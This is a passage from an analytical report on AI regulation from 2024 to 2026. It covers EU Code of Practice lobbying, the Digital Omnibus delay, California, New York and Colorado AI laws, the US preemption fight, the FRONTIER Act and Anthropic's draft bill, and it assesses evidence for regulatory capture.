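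The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, which developers had to assess, and additional ones, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional group, and the third draft made that change.

The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or used the same source. It does not show that the drafters copied them, but the drafters did make exactly the change the companies had asked for. This is the best documented case of companies helping to place a present harm below catastrophic risks. It supports only part of the distraction claim, because the arguments quoted in the investigation were that the draft went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation, not that AI could cause extinction.

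The companies had a legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires developers to assess four dangers every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have far more freedom to decide which of these need further work. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts made human-rights protections optional, which is close to the truth but leaves out the requirement to look for risks to those rights.

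Industry fought hardest over copyright. A non-profit representative told the investigators that the resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make reasonable efforts to get information. Most leading developers signed the final Code, but Meta refused. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not those on copyright and transparency. This fits the argument that some developers find duties about catastrophic risk less burdensome than duties about the material they have already used.

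European industry, by contrast, generally complained that both the Act and the Code go too far, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). In July 2025, the heads of dozens of large European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties.

The Code's treatment of discrimination arguably reflects a sensible division of work, since the Act's high-risk rules cover hiring and credit whatever model the software uses. That argument was stronger in the summer of 2025, when those rules were due to begin a year later.

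### The simplification package

The Commission was still refusing to delay the Act when the Code came out, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify European laws on data, privacy and AI. The AI part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

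Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the industry's submissions. It came out in January, before Parliament and the Council had finished their work, so the last column below adds what they passed. Dot Europe and DigitalEurope are trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies.

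| Subject | What industry asked for | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk | No duty to register them (Dot Europe) | Abolish the duty | Duty stays, with fewer details |
| Start of the high-risk duties | At least 12 months after technical standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Delay of almost a year and a half | Fixed dates, 16 and 12 months later than before |
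| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Allow it where necessary | Allow it where strictly necessary, with safeguards |

Industry got most of what it wanted from the Commission and somewhat less from the legislators. Registration matters because a company can exempt its own hiring software from the high-risk duties if it decides the software poses no significant risk. The public database will still list the software but will no longer summarise the company's reasons, though authorities can ask for the full assessment.

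The delay also exempts more systems, because a system first sold before the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying, in August 2030.

Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. Legislators added the ban on AI systems made for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which also covers systems that predictably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. They also gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises and impose fines over products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

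Since 2024, the present-harms camp has lost more than the safety camp. The high-risk rules, its largest set of protections, have not yet begun to apply, and the Code demoted discrimination. The duties on models with systemic risk began on time, and the package left them almost unchanged. Both camps lost out in 2025, when the Commission abandoned a separate liability proposal that would have helped people claim compensation for harm from AI. Nothing in these documents suggests that the safety camp traded the high-risk rules away. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute criticised the Commission alongside the rights groups, saying that its attempts to be friendly to business were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

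### Late standards, trade pressure or lobbying

Legislators gave a practical reason for the delay. Technical standards set out in detail how a company can meet a duty such as checking its data for bias, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then another in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

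Late standards explain why the high-risk duties were delayed. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule because developers of those models already had the Code to follow. But the late standards did not force the Commission to choose a delay, since companies can comply without them and the Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late. Industry also has a link to the late standards, because it supplies many of the experts on standards committees, though there is no evidence here that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

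In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on governments that tax or fine American technology companies. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US Mission to the European Union had sent the Commission a letter against the Code, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory the letter also pushed for a pause in applying the Act. But the Commission postponed duties that fall largely on European banks, employers and manufacturers, rather than starting with the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers. This suggests that trade pressure was not the main cause of the postponement. The threats may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, but its choice of which duties to postpone would not show that.

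Lobbying is the best explanation for the changes that delayed standards don't explain. A missing standard is no reason to stop listing the systems that companies have exempted, but two trade associations had asked for that change. The industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, though those figures cover every digital subject. Officials may still have wanted some of these changes for their own reasons. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the comparison, and none did.

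The comparison also found that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous one. Part of that rise may reflect better records, because the requirement to report meetings has covered all members only since November 2023.

It is also hard to say whether the public is worse off, which is the last of the three conditions for regulatory capture. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the package for lacking a comprehensive assessment of its effects and relying on one-sided estimates of savings. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues instead that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face the same excessive duties in December 2027. But if the rules would have protected job applicants and borrowers,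 the delay will have left them without that protection for 16 months, and for longer where older systems stay in use.

The next deadline should help distinguish between the explanations. If most of the standards are ready by the end of 2027 and the Commission still proposes another delay, it will need a reason other than unfinished standards.

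## American state laws and the fight over a single federal rule

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act, so both camps took their demands to state legislatures. The states mostly wrote separate laws for catastrophic risk and for present harms, and companies then asked Congress to override many of them.

### What California removed between SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's political arm among its sponsors. Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

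An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have created a state agency for frontier models, exposed developers to perjury charges if they lied about safety, and let the attorney general seek penalties before any harm had occurred. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators dropped the agency and most of the enforcement before harm. In August legislators removed the agency and the perjury clause, and limited the largest penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals.

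A written request, a matching amendment and the sponsor's explanation are unusually good evidence that a company changed a bill's text. They don't establish regulatory capture, because people disagree about whether the stricter version would have made Californians safer. After the amendment, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owned a competitor, supported it.

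Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it overlooked smaller models. Industry and several members of Congress from his own party had lobbied him hard against it, but whether he would have signed it without that pressure can only be inferred. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured making companies disclose more and checking what they disclosed. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

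The table compares the two Californian texts with New York's RAISE Act, which also changed a great deal before it became law.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as amended, due to apply from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Close to SB 53 |
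| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow a safety plan and release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

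SB 53 does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer with a vague plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the developer had been careful enough. SB 1047's penalties could also have been much larger. If the computation for a training run cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

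The newer law is stronger in one respect, since it makes large developers tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which the European Act mostly leaves out. AEI also defends the emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The law's effect depends heavily on how firmly officials apply it. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries it out will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

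Late in the process, in September 2025, legislators removed from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Technology companies generally oppose compulsory audits and may have influenced the change, but legislators may also have wanted to avoid a second veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's rules.

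### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amendments she wanted. The amendments removed the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and kept the deadline for most incident reports shorter than California's.

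OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law, and CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. This suggests that much of the industry preferred the final version. It is weaker evidence that the industry caused the change, because Governor Hochul said she wanted to match California, and her veto gave her plenty of power over the bill's wording without any help from lobbyists. But California had already dropped the strictest parts of its own bill, so matching it brought those concessions into New York's law.

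The similarity of the two laws weakens the industry's argument that federal preemption is needed to spare companies from fifty conflicting sets of state rules. A developer that complies with one state's frontier safety law already meets most of the other's requirements. The argument is more convincing for AI rules as a whole, which differ widely from state to state.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

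The present-harms camp's largest victory in a state legislature was the Colorado AI Act of May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at school, regardless of how much computation had gone into the model. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the system every year and tell people before using it on them. After an unfavourable decision, they had to explain the reasons and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

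Only the attorney general could sue, but the penalties could be large. Colorado's consumer law allows up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so an employer that broke the rules for 500 applicants might have faced a penalty of up to $10 million.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and soon asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they tried to agree on a simpler law, but the talks broke down over how developers and deployers should share liability, so they delayed the Act until the end of June 2026. In April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. The legislature then replaced the Act, which had never taken effect, with a law that relies mainly on notices and explanations and drops the general duty to prevent discrimination.

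Business pressure clearly mattered, since Polis had objected openly to the burden on companies, but it did not come only from AI developers. Hospitals, schools, banks and other employers would have had to do much of the compliance work, and several of their associations also wanted changes. The federal lawsuit and the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes added to the pressure, so nobody can say how much of the retreat was due to technology companies.

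The failed negotiations are better evidence of motives. Developers and deployers each wanted the other to pay for discriminatory decisions, a dispute unrelated to the risk of human extinction.

### Chatbots and children

Legislators had more success with rules to protect children. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, programs that imitate a friend or partner. The operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, a right the Colorado Act did not give to rejected applicants.

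Some supporters thought the bill had become too weak. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, withdrew its backing after late amendments narrowed the protections. It preferred a second bill, AB 1064, which would have denied children access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade associations campaigned against AB 1064. Newsom vetoed it the day he signed SB 243, saying it might lead to a total ban on such products for minors.

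Newsom's explanation resembles the trade associations' argument, but anyone who read the bill could have reached it independently, because a company can hardly prove what a chatbot will never say. The outcome fits a pattern in which governors accept duties to disclose, warn and respond, but reject duties that might keep a product off the market. Newsom applied that distinction to both catastrophic risk and children's safety.

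### The moratorium of 2025 and the vote against it

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority rather than the 60 votes bills usually need. Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money to satisfy the Senate's rules for budget bills.

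The moratorium was opposed by groups that otherwise had little in common. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators from all fifty states signed letters against it, and 17 Republican governors asked for its removal. Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it alongside civil rights organisations, unions and children's advocates. Musicians feared losing Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices. Steve Bannon campaigned against it on his podcast, and Dario Amodei wrote in the New York Times that it was too blunt. Several of the largest technology companies, meanwhile, wanted Congress to limit state laws.

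Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists. Child-safety groups and others attacked the exceptions as too narrow, and she withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

Senators were less enthusiastic about state regulation than the result suggests. Cruz voted for the amendment after the compromise collapsed, and his allies had little reason to defend a losing proposal during an all-night session. But the vote does show that the industry's money and White House allies were not enough to save a proposal that offered its opponents no concessions.

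### The executive order and the White House Accord

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language, and President Trump called for a single federal standard. Supporters had hoped to pass preemption through that year's defence bill, but Congress left it out. In December Trump issued an executive order that Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, describes as aiming for a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

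The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The only state law it named was Colorado's, which it said forced AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. It asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave those on child safety alone.

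A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and a conflict is difficult to show where Congress has passed no statute. The order's main effect may therefore be to make state legislators worry about lawsuits and lost grants. But ABC News reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

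The administration later turned to agreements with companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

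The accord could be more demanding than SB 53 because it involves auditors, which the law does not require. But the accord is voluntary and lacks the law's $1 million penalty, and companies can help set the standards. It also doesn't override state law. Companies may well cite it as a reason for states not to act, as they have with earlier voluntary policies, but legislators would be free to reject that argument.

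### The FRONTIER Act and the coalition against preemption

After the moratorium's defeat, supporters of preemption needed to offer something in return. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Republican representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill, and Lori Trahan was partly persuaded by news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. At least one sponsor therefore had a reason to act that did not come from lobbying.

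Their first draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, kept most of the coalition together. More than 130 organisations from both camps opposed it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that some in industry and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force also opposed it.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two sponsors introduced in July, offered stricter federal duties and a narrower override of state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years must also publish a safety plan and undergo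 a yearly audit. In the top tier, companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending must let a licensed evaluator assess their safety work continuously.

A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a crime by the model or a loss of control. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, unless the Secretary found again that the danger remained. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court.

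In return, states could no longer require developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. The clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' frontier law. States would keep their rules on how businesses use AI, their laws protecting children and their general laws, such as those on fraud. Their attorneys general could also help enforce the federal Act. The present-harms camp would therefore lose far less than it would have under the moratorium, but it would also gain little, since none of the bill's duties concerns discrimination.

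Part of the coalition changed sides. *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, calling the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had fought the moratorium, considered it a step in the right direction but said that important issues remained. The list shows that some safety advocates would accept preemption in exchange for large enough concessions, but not how many groups were satisfied, because a sponsor will collect praise and leave out criticism.

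The auditing institute AVERI also responded positively to the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives a new Commerce official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans and the rules for licensing evaluators. If the bill overrode state laws immediately, the state duties could disappear about six months before the federal rules existed, or longer if the official missed the deadline.

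Blackburn's position changed too. She had led the vote against a moratorium that offered nothing in return for blocking state laws. A summary from her office now describes her own bill, which would require large developers to manage catastrophic risks and report on them to the Department of Homeland Security, and would override state laws on the same subject. But in September, 20 groups asked senators to let states go further than federal law. They included Public Knowledge, which had endorsed the FRONTIER Act.

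The coalition stayed united against a ban on state laws with no federal replacement, and mostly united against the broad June draft. It split once the override covered mainly the state laws that the bill's own rules would replace.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluation of catastrophic risk and override state laws on frontier models. Accounts by Stanciuc and by Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, show that the two differed in how much power they gave the government.

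| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A Commerce official licenses and oversees them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| Changing the rules | The official can set minimum requirements for safety plans | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
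| State powers | No separate state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | A similar override, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Critics objected most to the court procedure. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make an order against a frontier model harder to obtain than under existing law.

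Bullock repeated his warning that auditors would compete to be the least bothersome. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a federal law canceling state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could tighten the rules, which is a serious weakness given the company's regular warnings about how fast AI is improving.

Hashim was otherwise scathing about the draft but preferred its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the automation of AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act. There is also a case for requiring a court's approval. In June the administration had forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline through an order the company considered disproportionate, and a judge could have required officials to justify it. But Anthropic could have asked for what the FRONTIER Act provides, which is a fast administrative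 hearing after an emergency order and then review in court. The government would then not have to wait for a judge while an imminent danger continued.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language for a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply, in which Cimino also said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so leaving out stronger measures was a choice.

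The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic sought, but legislators have not adopted its wording, so it does not yet show that the company changed a law. It also complicates the picture of Anthropic as the developer that asks for strict rules. The company wanted duties for every frontier developer, which would burden it too, but it also wanted strong protection against the one power that could stop it from selling a model.

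### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The FRONTIER Act remains the main federal bill on catastrophic risk. The House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won control of both houses. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

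Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning states could adopt stronger protections.

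The two proposals give the new Congress a clear choice about preemption. Supporters of a single rule will argue, as Londono (2026) does in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. The outline of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to what the September coalition asked for, though it too concentrates on frontier models. Either proposal will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and he has wanted one federal standard since 2025.
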